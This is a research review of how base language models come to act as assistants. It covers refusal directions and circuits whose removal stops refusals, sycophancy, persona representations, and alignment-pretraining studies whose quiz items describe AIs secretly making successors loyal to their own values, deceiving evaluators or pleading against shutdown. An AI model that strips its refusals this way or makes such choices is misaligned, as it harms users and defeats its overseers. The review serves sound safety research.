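Lin and colleagues also fed answers from the chat version of Llama 2 7B to the base model one token at a time. The chat version's token was the base model's most likely next token 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The two models differed mostly early in the answers and on words such as "However", "cannot" and "sorry". Lin and colleagues conclude that post-training mainly teaches a style.

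That conclusion seems too strong. At every step the base model had the chat version's answer so far in its context, and a text that already begins "Thank you for asking!" is recognisably an assistant's reply. A few tokens can also determine the rest of an answer, such as whether it starts with "I can" or "I cannot". The measurement is better evidence that a few assistant-like words are enough for a base model to continue in the same manner.

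### Base models that refuse harmful requests

Base models sometimes refuse harmful requests, though many people assumed that models learn to do so only in post-training. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models (Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's LLaMA 1 7B) and to a chat version of each. On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests.

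Each model needed a different layout. The Qwen base model worked with its chat version's template unchanged. Gemma mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense after its own template, so the researchers relabelled the second speaker from "model" to "assistant" and added colons after the names. For LLaMA they used only the labels "USER" and "ASSISTANT". Vicuna, LLaMA's chat version, normally also gets a short description of a helpful assistant, but the researchers left this out so that the base model wouldn't learn too much from the prefix.

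Kissane and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". This misses refusals with unusual wording, and it doesn't distinguish objections to a request from claims of not knowing how to fulfil it. They also generated replies by always taking the most likely token, so a refusal that is slightly more likely than the alternatives counts the same as a near-certain one, and a small edit to the prefix can change the refusal rate a lot. For this reason, they advise against reading much into the exact percentages.

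The low refusal rate for harmless requests shows that the refusals depended on the content of the request. If three models average 3%, none of them can have refused more than about 10% of harmless requests. A model that apologised whenever it was labelled an assistant would have refused far more.

#### Adding and removing a refusal direction

The researchers then used a method from Arditi and colleagues to see whether base and chat models refuse by the same mechanism. Like Karvonen's skill direction, the refusal direction $r$ is a difference between average activations, here those on 32 harmful instructions minus those on 32 harmless ones. To induce refusals, they added a multiple of it to the activation $a$ at every token in one layer:

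$$a'=a+\alpha r$$

To prevent refusals, they removed whatever part of the activation pointed along that direction, at every token and in every layer. With $\hat r$ for $r$ scaled to length one, this is

$$a'=a-(a\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r$$

Adding the direction made the base models refuse over 88% of harmful requests, and it could make them refuse harmless ones too. This worked whether the direction came from the base model or from its chat version. In Qwen and Gemma, removing the direction stopped nearly all of the base model's refusals.

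Removing a direction is a more informative test than adding it. Adding it strongly enough may make a model refuse through a process it wouldn't normally use, but if removing it stops the refusals, the model's ordinary refusals must depend on it. The results therefore suggest that post-training strengthened a mechanism that Qwen and Gemma already had.

LLaMA 1 7B refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were terse, whereas Vicuna's included long moral explanations. Removing the refusal direction did not stop the base model's refusals. It did stop Vicuna's, but only when the direction came from Vicuna's own activations rather than the base model's. Adding the base model's direction often produced what Kissane and colleagues call an "incompetent refusal", a reply that the model doesn't understand the request or can't help.

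All of LLaMA 1's web text predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022, while Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 came later. The difference might therefore come from chatbot transcripts in the newer models' training data. But LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model that sometimes just repeated the instruction, and with only one such model, the comparison can't separate the effects of age and ability.

#### Refusal circuits

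Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, found similar rates in newer base models, 48% for Llama 3 8B and 35% for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a different set of harmful requests. They then searched each network for a "refusal circuit", a small set of components that can produce refusals by itself. When they left less than 1% of the candidate components active, each model refused every harmful request in the test, and when they switched off only those components, it refused none. On another test, switching them off raised Qwen's compliance with harmful requests from 33% to 89%, while switching off the same number of random components had a much smaller effect.

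These results are less clear-cut than they look, because the search was itself a kind of training. An optimiser chose the components so that they would produce refusals on their own and the rest of the network would comply. It may have built a refusing circuit from suitable parts as much as found one that the base model was already using. Separate searches on one model also gave circuits that shared only about 26% of their components. The large increase in compliance is still good evidence that the chosen components contribute to refusals, but not that they are the only ones that do.

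### Two sentences about a helpful assistant

A comment under the post by Kissane and colleagues describes a small follow-up that shows how much framing can matter. It used Pythia 12B, which was trained on the Pile, a public collection of text from 2020. With only the labels "User" and "Assistant" around the request, Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests and often wrote nonsense.

The commenter then tried the description normally used with Vicuna, which introduces a chat between a curious user and an artificial intelligence assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers". Pythia now refused 100% of the harmful requests, though many of the refusals were incompetent.

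The description doesn't mention refusing, and its promise of helpful answers should, if anything, make refusals rarer. Bayes' rule may explain the refusals, because the description changes which kinds of document the text is likely to come from. The bare labels could come from a software manual, a help forum or a script, while the description leaves little doubt that the second speaker is a machine. In text from 2020 or earlier, machines that talk to people often apologise and fail. Voice assistants said that they hadn't understood, and the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* apologised to an astronaut as it refused to let him back into the ship. A model trained on such text could well predict an apology here, although nobody has traced Pythia's refusals to particular documents.

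The change may also have been smaller than a jump from 13% to 100% suggests. If the commenter always took the most likely token, as the original experiment did, an apology only had to become the most likely opening. Suppose its probability rose from 30% to 40% while the best alternative stayed at 35%. The measured refusal rate for that request would go from 0 to 100%, but sampling at temperature one would show an increase of only ten points.

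The comment gives no refusal rate for harmless requests with the description in place, so we can't tell whether the description made Pythia more cautious about harm or just more likely to refuse any request, even one for a banana bread recipe. The result is informal and nobody seems to have repeated it, though it would be easy to check.

### Do base models agree with the user?

In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported that their larger models agreed strongly with users even before any reinforcement learning, although many researchers blame post-training for sycophancy in chatbots. In one test, a user gives a short biography and an opinion, such as that recent research on language models has made remarkable progress, then asks whether the assistant agrees with a claim that contradicts this opinion. The test compares the probabilities of "agree" and "disagree". Larger models sided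 with the user more often, while further reinforcement learning made little difference.

An independent researcher ran the same kind of test on OpenAI's models in 2023 and found almost no sycophancy in the base models. The original GPT-3 agreed with the user 53.7% of the time, and a newer base model, davinci-002, 53.5%. Chance would be 50%. Two of OpenAI's post-trained models were clearly sycophantic. An OpenAI employee later reported 56.7% for GPT-4's base model over 1,000 questions, which is slightly above chance.

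People proposed several explanations for the disagreement:

- **Scoring.** The Anthropic team counted how often the user's answer was the more probable one, while the rerun averaged its probability. Switching to Anthropic's measure barely changed the results for OpenAI's models.
- **Wording.** Anthropic's prompts had the assistant begin with "I believe the best answer is". Adding these words moved GPT-3 from 53.7% to 56.7% and davinci-002 from 53.5% to 52.6%.
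- **Earlier training.** Anthropic's supposed base model might already have learned from assistant dialogues.

The last explanation was the most interesting because Anthropic did have a method for this. In what Askell and colleagues call context distillation, developers train a model to behave without their fourteen conversations as the original model behaves with them. If $C$ is the conversations, $p_0$ the original model and $p_\theta$ the new one, the training minimises the difference between two distributions over text:

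$$L(\theta)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X\mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

A model trained with context distillation would no longer be a base model in the sense used here, and its sycophancy could come from the agreeable assistant in the conversations. However, Perez replied that the study had not used context distillation, so this explanation fails unless he was mistaken.

Perez and colleagues suggested that base models learn sycophancy from online discussions between people who share the same views. This is plausible, but OpenAI's models presumably learned from plenty of such discussions too, so it doesn't explain why the two companies' models differ. Differences in the training text are still the most likely cause, but neither company has published enough about its text for outsiders to check.

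Part of the confusion may come from using "sycophancy" for several behaviours. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separates two of these behaviours in 13 open checkpoints from five model families. Every base model deferred to claims in the prompt and ranked the sources of those claims in the same order as its post-trained versions. Dropping an answer because the user objects was largely absent from the base models but present in every post-trained checkpoint.

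The 2022 test is closer to deference, since the user's opinion comes before the model has answered anything. Deference also makes sense for a next-token predictor, because a claim in a document is evidence about what the rest of it will contain. In ordinary text, people who have just given an answer often defend it, which might be why base models rarely change their answers.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) uses a more careful design to study changes of answer across 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining. A user describes a moral dilemma, and the researchers write the assistant's first verdict, trying both possible verdicts. The user's next turn gives an opinion, challenges the verdict or contains only filler. The filler serves as a control, because a base model may change its answer for no reason, and a test without filler would count those changes as sycophancy.

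### Where does the assistant come from?

Base models could have learned assistant behaviour in three ways. Chatbot transcripts may have leaked into their web data, developers may have filtered the data or added synthetic dialogues, and people have long written about helpers who answer questions and sometimes decline to.

Leaked transcripts can't be the whole explanation, because models trained before ChatGPT show the same behaviours. The models that Askell and colleagues prompted date from 2021, and Pythia's text dates from 2020. LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful requests. According to Kissane and colleagues, Llama 2's pretraining text stops in September 2022, so its base models' high scores when given three examples don't depend on ChatGPT transcripts either.

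Leaks could still explain the style of newer refusals, since many of Qwen's and Gemma's read like a chatbot's, and ordinary people rarely begin a sentence with "As an AI". But these models are poor evidence for accidental leaks because their developers also changed the training data on purpose. A commenter on the post pointed out that Google had filtered unsafe material out of Gemma 2's training text, and that Alibaba had added instruction data and synthetic text to Qwen 2's. Alibaba has said less about Qwen 1.5, the version in the experiment. *SimpleRL-Zoo* similarly attributes the instruction-following of the Qwen 2.5 base models to extensive synthetic data in pretraining.

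Filtering can make a model refuse more often without adding a single refusal. Suppose the raw text contains 100 replies to harmful requests, of which 10 are refusals and 90 comply. If a filter removes 80 of the replies that comply and none of the refusals, half of the remaining 20 replies are refusals, and a good predictor should refuse 50% of the time instead of 10%. (These numbers are invented, and nobody outside Google knows the real ones for Gemma.)

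Developers can also make a base model's behaviour safer by adding text to its pretraining data. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) compares base models that its researchers pretrained with and without passages of reflection about safety. Before any post-training, the ordinary model produced harmful completions 9.89% of the time on one test. The reflections reduced this to 2.92%, and a variant of the method reduced it to 1.01%. The experiment can't show that the same thing happened with Qwen or Gemma.

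Ordinary human text is the best available explanation for the refusals of older models. People online often say that they can't help or don't know how to do something, and incompetent refusals sound the same. Harmful requests also tend to ask for things that few people know how to do, so such replies should be more common after them than after a request for a recipe. However, a commenter who looked for Pythia-style refusals in the Pile found none. A model can produce a refusal it has never seen in that exact form by combining an apology from one kind of document with an assistant from another, but the failed search leaves the explanation incomplete.

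Some assistant transcripts contain traces of such mixtures. Liu and colleagues used DeepSeek's template to pose a problem about Pascal's triangle to DeepSeek-V3-Base, which they call "a nearly pure base model". The model's answer included the aside "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking." The stage direction looks more like part of a chat room exchange or a comic story than a chatbot's answer.

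Human-written text seems to be enough to produce a rough assistant that sometimes refuses, while chatbot transcripts and deliberate changes to the data probably account for much of the polish in newer base models. It is unclear how much each of those two contributes. Researchers could investigate this with a fully open model such as Olmo 3. They could give the same harmful and harmless requests to checkpoints from before and after mid-training, when its developers added instruction data, and search the text used before mid-training for chatbot transcripts. They could also keep the requests fixed and change only the second speaker's label. One commenter under the refusal post predicted that a "henchman" would be much less scrupulous than an "assistant".

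## Which characters do base models play, and where do they come from?

A base model can play almost any character found in its training text. AI characters are unusual because, until recently, nearly everything people wrote about them was fiction or speculation. One experiment measured how often base models answering as an AI chose misaligned actions, meaning actions that go against the wishes of the people responsible for the system. A model trained on ordinary web text chose them 45% of the time, compared with 9% for a model whose training text also included many documents about well-behaved AIs.

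### From a label to a character

A name is fairly weak evidence about a speaker's persona. "Gertrude", for example, suggests an older woman. A role such as "nurse" is stronger evidence because it implies a vocabulary, some knowledge and a set of duties.

A speaker's earlier lines can outweigh the speaker's label. Suppose the label "Doctor" makes a competent doctor 20 times as likely as a quack. The speaker then treats a broken arm with crystals, which a quack is 100 times as likely to do as a competent doctor. The odds are now 5 to 1 in favour of a quack, so the model should predict more bad advice, including on subjects that haven't come up yet.

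A model can learn how nurses talk from text that nurses wrote, but for AI characters it has had to rely mostly on text by people imagining them. Tice, Radmard and colleagues point out in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) that this material ranges from fiction to technical papers about AIs that deceive their developers. Newer training text also includes transcripts of real chatbots. All of this text is relevant to predicting what follows a prefix that starts with "You are an AI".

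Tice and colleagues use the term "alignment prior" for the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on when it acts as a given persona. This prior is a weighted average over the characters that fit the persona's label, just as the model's next-word predictions are a weighted average over possible sources of the text.

Suppose the label "AI" gives a 60% weight to helpful machines, which misbehave 10% of the time, and a 40% weight to rogue machines, which misbehave 95% of the time. These numbers are invented. The model should then choose the misaligned action 44% of the time. If developers tripled the amount of text about helpful machines, the weight on them would rise to 82% and the rate of misaligned actions would fall to about 25%.

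This calculation skips a step. A news report describes an AI from the outside, but the model has to continue the prefix with the AI's own decision, so it must turn a description into behaviour. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment with made-up aliases involved a similar step, since their model used definitions from its training text to answer questions in a different format. It isn't obvious that this would also work for something as complicated as a character.

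### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three chat models play 275 roles, including an editor, a jester and a ghost, to find out how networks represent characters. They combined five instructions for each role with 240 questions, such as how the character views people who take credit for others' work, which gave 1,200 responses per role. Another model judged whether each response was in character. To get a vector for each role, the researchers averaged the network's activations over the responses that passed.

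In all three models, these vectors differed most along a direction running from characters such as ghosts and bards to roles such as consultants and reviewers. The roles fell in much the same order along it in each model, with correlations above 0.92 between models. Each model's ordinary assistant persona lay close to the consultants' end.

Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between the average activation when the model answers as itself, $\bar a$, and the average of the $K$ role vectors $r_k$:

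$$v=\bar a-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}r_k$$

The table gives some of the roles whose vectors were most and least similar to the ordinary assistant's.

| Chat model | Most similar roles | Least similar roles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | Generalist, specialist, summarizer | Fool, zealot, poet |
| Qwen 3 32B | Interpreter, facilitator, moderator | Poet, leviathan, pirate |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Generalist, interpreter, teacher | Procrastinator, fool, narcissist |

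These results come from chat models, so they could be due entirely to post-training. Lu and colleagues therefore ran the base version of Gemma 2 27B on the chat version's responses and repeated the analysis. The main directions were nearly identical, so the base model evidently distinguishes a ghost's text from a consultant's in much the same way as the chat model. But the chat model started as a copy of the base model, and both were processing the same text, so similar activations aren't very surprising. The base model also only read the responses and didn't have to play any of the roles itself.

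Unlike the first test, a second one had base models write text. Lu and colleagues took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the corresponding base models. The base models then continued prefixes such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", which gave no other information about the speaker. For each prefix and steering strength, the researchers generated 400 continuations and had a chat model sort them into categories.

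Steering towards the assistant led to more speakers with supportive or professional jobs, such as therapists and consultants. Far fewer speakers described a spiritual or religious purpose, and more described themselves as friendly, kind or helpful. Gemma's speakers also became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and curious. In its summary of the work, Anthropic also lists coaches among the human types that base models associate with the axis.

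Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant mainly inherits from helpful human characters and acquires other associations, such as being an AI, in post-training. The first claim is plausible. The second is harder to judge from this test, because people write "My job is to" far more often than AIs do, so the prefix can't reveal much about the AI characters in a base model. An opening such as "The computer replied" would be a fairer test of whether the axis also selects a particular kind of machine.

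The steering experiment is also evidence about whether base models represent a source or just copy the surface of the text. Adding one direction changed both the speaker's job and personality while the prefix stayed the same. The direction acts more like an inferred character than a feature that controls only sarcasm. However, kindness and a career in therapy are related, so the result doesn't settle the question.

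A single axis also leaves out most of what defines a character. On ordinary chat responses, all the persona directions together accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. In chat models, the angel and demon characters are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

The human characters seem to survive post-training. When Lu and colleagues told the chat model Qwen 3 32B that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it replied that Alibaba had developed it. When they steered it away from the assistant character and asked the same question, it replied that it was born in São Paulo.

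### Training on documents about AI

Tice and colleagues tested directly whether text about AI in the training data changes how a base model behaves as an AI. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary text. For the second, they used a list of keywords to remove most text about AI, about 9% of the pretraining documents, and replaced it with other text. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AIs behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

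The test had 4,174 questions, which the chat model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from articles, podcasts and a textbook on AI safety. Each question described a situation and offered two actions. In one question, the AI had to design its successor and could either pass on the developers' goals or make the successor loyal to the AI's own values and hide this from the evaluators. Every prefix began by telling the model that it was an artificial intelligence and ended just before the letter of the answer. The researchers used four layouts and put the options in both orders.

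For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, other language models wrote thousands of documents about an AI in a similar situation. The documents explain why the AI chose one action and rejected the other. They include research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, science fiction and film summaries. The researchers generated no documents for the 1,503 questions based on the textbook, so that they could test whether any effect carried over to new situations.

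They also trained versions in which the artificial documents appeared only in an extra billion tokens at the end of training. The table gives the share of misaligned choices for both kinds of model.

| Text about AI in the training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 39.6% |
| Mostly removed | 30.9% | 21.7% |
| Misaligned examples added throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% |
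| Misaligned examples added at the end | 73.5% | 67.9% |
| Aligned examples added throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% |
| Aligned examples added at the end | 0.9% | 0.6% |

The aligned examples had a large effect, even on questions without matching documents. Misaligned examples spread throughout training had a small effect, and none on those questions. Models trained on examples at the end changed much more in both directions, although they had seen only about a tenth as many artificial tokens. These documents made up half of the final billion tokens, so they were far more concentrated than in the other models. A base model's alignment prior may therefore depend a good deal on the last text in its training.

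The model trained on misaligned examples throughout became markedly less misaligned early in mid-training, even though the share of such examples stayed the same. Nobody can explain this drop, but because of it, the 50.8% figure may understate the effect that misaligned examples can have.

#### How bad is 45%?

Each question has two options, so random guessing would produce a misaligned choice 50% of the time. The 44.7% for ordinary text is close to this, so it isn't good evidence that an ordinary base model has a misaligned AI character. The model may have no strong prediction about what an AI would do.

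A model may also favour an option because of its position. The researchers presented the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first would score 50%. The model trained on ordinary text had the strongest position bias, but for most prompts the models picked the first option between 40% and 60% of the time. At 60%, a model could be ignoring the content of 20% of the questions. That would raise the 30.9% for filtered text only to about 35%, so position bias probably explains just part of the difference between filtered and ordinary text.

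The results far from 50%, such as 9.2%, 0.9% and 73.5%, are much stronger evidence that the documents changed the model's answers. But they don't show how broad the change was. In the paper's example questions, the aligned action is very often to report something to human overseers, so a model that had learned only that AIs report things to humans would do well on such questions.

A personality test also suggests that the change was fairly narrow. The test includes questions such as whether it is okay to destroy somebody's business as payback, and the prompt again began with a prefix describing the model as an AI. The aligned examples lowered the scores for psychopathy and Machiavellianism but hardly changed those for the five main personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. If the documents had given the model an entirely new character, those five traits would probably have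 changed more.

Tice and colleagues trained only one model for each condition, because a full run cost about $35,000. Their margins of error therefore cover changes in the prompt but not differences between training runs. The largest effects are unlikely to be due to chance, since they appear in several versions of the experiment, but a difference of six points might be.

### Is it only the AI that changes?

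An alignment prior belongs to a particular persona, and all of these rates are for one persona in one kind of document, an AI taking a quiz. The results don't show how often the same model would write a treacherous robot into a story, or whether a human character would also become more honest after training on aligned AIs.

Tice and colleagues tried one other persona. They wrote 28,872 stories about a virtuous entity whose name was a special token, added them to the training text, and then told the model that it was this entity. The model made fewer misaligned choices than one trained on ordinary text. They regard this as some evidence that developers can create alignment priors for other personas. However, they had also removed most text about AI from this model's training data, which lowers the rate of misaligned choices even without the stories, so the comparison can't show how much the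 stories contributed.

They varied the sentence about being an AI only in post-trained models, where the differences due to pretraining were smaller but still present. Adding "You are an AI assistant" raised the share of misaligned choices from 34.9% to 41.0% for the model pretrained on ordinary text, but only from 30.8% to 31.4% for the model pretrained on filtered text. We would expect this if the sentence makes a model draw on unflattering text about AIs, since the filtered model had seen little of that text.

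But the same sentence, which names the speaker as an AI, lowered the rate for a post-trained Llama 2 7B from 44.1% to 29.6%. Llama's developers may have trained it to behave well when a prompt describes the speaker as an AI. Even without the sentence, many of the situations imply that the speaker is an AI, because they mention its weights, training or successor.

A better control would be to rewrite the situations with people in place of the AI. For example, an employee training her replacement could pass on the company's priorities or secretly pass on her own. If the added documents changed only the AI's choices, they would have changed the AI persona. If they also changed the employee's choices, the model might have learned something more general, such as that characters in this kind of quiz do the right thing. Researchers could run this test on the base models that Tice and colleagues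 have released.

### Which documents make the difference?

Filtering shows that text about AI matters as a whole, but not whether novels or technical papers matter more. The keyword list removed serious safety research and text mentioning OpenAI, along with text mentioning HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The list was also deliberately broad and removed a good deal of writing about science, software and the military, so the two models differ in more than the text about AI they were trained on.

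Filtering also worked less well than adding good examples. In the invented calculation above, removing every rogue machine would have lowered the rate to that of the helpful ones. But a real model trained on hardly any text about AI has to base its AI character on something else. Tice and colleagues suggest that their filtered model had probably learned little about why an action such as deceiving an evaluator might be harmful, whereas the added documents often describe an AI that considers a bad action and decides against it.

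Fiction seems to have been less effective than expository text. In one variant, Tice and colleagues added old novels rewritten to include a good AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. These novels and the stories about the virtuous entity both reduced misaligned choices much less than the main set of documents. Models may learn less about a character from stories because much of their text is plot and scenery. The difference could also come from subject, since the main documents described the situations in the test and the stories mostly did not. To separate genre from subject, researchers would have to write both kinds of text about the same situations.

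*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B either on institutional documents linking AI assistants with compassion for animals or on questions with compassionate answers. Training on the documents led to a score of 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for the questions and answers. This comparison offers little evidence about genre in base models, because it used the post-trained version of Llama and the documents supplied about 27 times as many relevant tokens.

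Training a new model for every kind of document would be expensive. Influence functions offer a cheaper way to trace a particular reply to the training text. They estimate how much more likely the reply would be if a training document $z$ had counted slightly more:

$$I(z)=\nabla_\theta\ln p_\theta(\text{reply}\mid\text{prefix})^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ln p_\theta(z)$$

The first term is the change in the parameters $\theta$ that would make the reply more likely, and the last is the change that would make the document more likely. If the two point in similar directions, the document supports the reply. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the training loss curves and corrects for some parameters being easier to change than others. It is far too large to compute exactly for a model with billions of parameters, so researchers have to approximate it.

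Grosse and colleagues (2023) used influence functions to study how large language models generalise, and Tice and colleagues suggest using such methods to find the pretraining documents that most affect alignment. For example, a researcher could take a model's reply in which an AI character pleads not to be switched off, and check whether the most influential documents are novels, safety papers or chatbot transcripts. A high influence score wouldn't prove that the model had learned the character from that document, since the document might score highly just because it shares a phrase with the reply. The scores also estimate the effect of small changes in a document's weight, so they may not predict what would happen if a whole genre were removed. Training models with and without that genre would test how accurate the estimates are.

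### Descriptions of the people who use AI

Training text also describes the user, the other speaker in an assistant transcript. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on articles, forum threads and other documents about how people use chatbots. The documents covered the same 1,625 situations for every copy, and only the users' main motive, such as helping or exploiting others, differed between copies.

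The copy trained on exploitative users attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the others. In a game where it could send up to $10 to a partner, who might return some of the money, it sent an average of 8 cents to a person with a record of returning very little and $7.19 to a random device with the same record. The training had therefore made it distrust people in particular. Training on documents about misaligned AIs had different effects, which suggests that a model's picture of users is at least partly separate from its picture of AIs.

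Kumar and colleagues trained models that had already been through post-training, so these experiments can only serve as a comparison for base models. The effect could be broader in a base model, because it also plays the user. If documents about exploitative users changed a base model in the same way, it might write a ruder or more manipulative user as well as a more suspicious assistant. A researcher could test this by prompting the model with some transcripts that end at the start of the user's turn and others that end at the start of the assistant's.

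## How do researchers find contexts that bring out behaviour standard tests miss?

Researchers can put the same question into several kinds of document, have a base model continue each one, and count how often a behaviour appears. A brief search found no published study that does this for several genres and behaviours at once in a current base model, although all the methods needed already exist.

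If a model infers from a web address that a text's source is disreputable, we might expect an address that makes the model less accurate to make it more toxic too. Gao and colleagues probably came closest to testing this, with small models they had trained themselves. They tested 4chan's and Fact Monster's addresses on quiz questions, but for toxicity they tested only Wikipedia's, so their results can't show whether the same address has both effects.

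### Crossing genre with speaker

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a base model repeats popular misconceptions more often in some genres than in others, and whether it matters if the speaker is an AI. The researcher collects 435 questions that have a popular wrong answer, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles, and puts each question into documents of six genres. Every document stops just before a speaker named Tom answers. Each document has two versions, and only one introduces Tom as an AI.

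| Genre | How Tom comes to answer | Tom as a person | Tom as an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia entry | The article quotes him on popular beliefs | A radio presenter | An AI radio presenter |
| News article | A reporter asks him | A local resident | The local library's AI |
| FAQ page | He answers visitors' questions | A volunteer | The website's AI |
| Forum thread | He writes the next reply | A long-standing member | The forum's AI |
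| Short story | A boy asks him in the kitchen | The boy's uncle | The family's AI |
| Interview transcript | It is his turn to speak | A guest | An AI guest |

Six genres and two kinds of speaker make 12 combinations, or cells, and a design that tests all of them is called a crossed design. Each question appears in all 12 cells, so no genre gets easier questions or a different topic. The human Toms should have no medical training, since a doctor might give better answers for reasons unrelated to being human.

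All 12 cells have a speaker, so they can't show what difference a speaker makes. To test that, the researcher would add a third version of each document in which nobody speaks and the text goes on to answer the question. That makes 18 cells and separates the effect of a dialogue frame from the effect of an AI speaker.

Prefixes that are being compared should be about equally long, because a longer prefix usually gives more evidence about the source. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested this with artificial languages. After five tokens, classifiers applied to the activations of some models trained with source labels could identify the hidden source no better than chance. Models trained without labels did better on these short prompts. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found a related effect in small models trained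 on real web text. Training with web addresses raised the average score on nine tests from 46.7% to 47.8% when the prompt included five solved examples, but only to 46.9% when it included none. Fan and colleagues think the longer prompt helped the model infer what kind of text it was reading, though the solved examples also showed the model how to do the task.

Finally, the researcher grades every continuation by the same rule, such as whether Tom asserts the popular wrong answer. If graders excused a false claim in a forum because it might be a joke, they would create a difference between genres that didn't come from the model. Removing the prefix and the layout before grading helps prevent this.

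### When genre and speaker act together

Testing every combination takes more work than changing one thing at a time, but it can reveal behaviour that neither change brings out alone. Suppose the behaviour is making threats, and a base model gives a weight of 1% to fiction about hostile machines. In such fiction the speaker makes a threat half of the time, and in all other text never. A short-story setting multiplies the odds of this source by ten, and so does an AI speaker. (All of these numbers are invented.)

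| Rate of threats | Tom is a person | Tom is an AI |
|---|---|---|
| News article | 0.5% | 4.6% |
| Short story | 4.6% | 25.1% |

A researcher who changed only the genre, and then only the speaker, would see two increases of about four points and might expect a rate of about 9% for both together. The actual rate is 25%. Statisticians call this an interaction, which means that the effect of one feature depends on the other. Its size is the difference between two differences:

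$$(25.1-4.6)-(4.6-0.5)\approx 16\text{ points}$$

Both clues are evidence for the same source, so their effects on the odds multiply, which can explain this interaction without a special mechanism for AIs in stories. It would be more surprising if an AI speaker made threats rarer in FAQ pages but more common in short stories. That would suggest that the label "AI" brings out different characters in different genres, so a single alignment prior for "the AI persona" would be a misleading average.

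In the post-trained models of Tice and colleagues, the sentence in the prompt about being an AI made a clear difference only after pretraining on ordinary text. Testing only the model pretrained on filtered text would have suggested that the sentence hardly matters.

To estimate such effects from many cells at once, researchers can use logistic regression, which models the odds of the behaviour. For genre $g$ and speaker $f$, with rate $r_{gf}$,

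$$\ln\frac{r_{gf}}{1-r_{gf}}=\mu+\alpha_g+\beta_f+\gamma_{gf}$$

Here $\mu$ is a baseline, $\alpha_g$ the effect of the genre, $\beta_f$ the effect of the speaker, and $\gamma_{gf}$ their interaction. *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (2026) used a regression of this type, with message framing and model identity as predictors.

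### How many continuations does it take?

The 435 questions come from a standard formula for comparing two rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$, with average $\bar p$:

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a rise from 5% to 10%, $n$ is about 435 independent continuations per cell, or 5,220 for all 12 cells. At 200 tokens each, they total about a million tokens, a small job for most open models. Writing the documents and grading the continuations would take much more effort.

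Detecting an interaction takes more data, about 730 continuations per cell if three cells have a rate of 5% and the fourth has 10%. Twelve cells also make 66 possible pairs, and about three of them would differ at the 5% level by chance even if genre and speaker had no effect. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, corrects for this across all comparisons, including unreported ones. A researcher can also plan a few comparisons in advance. Comparing only the two Toms within each genre makes six tests, and dividing the 5% level by six raises the number of continuations needed per cell to about 670.

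As with any count of zero, finding no threats in 300 independent continuations still allows a true rate of about 1%.

These numbers all assume that the continuations are independent, and repeated continuations of one prefix are not. If a particular story happens to make Tom sound like a crank, all 15 continuations of that story will tend to be bad. When $m$ continuations share a prefix and their results have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the estimated rate grows by a factor of

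$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With 29 prefixes, 15 continuations of each and a correlation of 0.2 between continuations of the same prefix, the design effect is 3.8. The 435 continuations therefore give only about as much information as 114 independent ones.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that allowing for groups of related questions made the standard error about three times as large on DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, and 1.9 times as large on MGSM, which asks the same mathematics problems in ten languages. The paper also calculates the benefit of repeated sampling when the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from zero to one across the questions. A second answer to each question then reduces the variance by a third, but even unlimited answers can't reduce it by more than two thirds. Adding new prefixes is therefore usually more useful than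 sampling more continuations of the old ones.

Using the same questions in every cell also helps. Miller recommends comparing two models question by question, and the same method works for one model in two contexts. By his formula, a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of scores halves the variance of the difference, though he writes that it falls by a third, which looks like a mistake. The correlation is likely to be lower with single yes-or-no results and rates of 5% or 10%, so it is safer to plan for the full 435.

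Setting the temperature to zero also makes the results less noisy, but Miller advises against it because it can change the average score. In one of his examples, a model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly across questions between one third and one. Its average score is 67% at temperature one and 75% at temperature zero.

### Comparing option probabilities or grading sampled text

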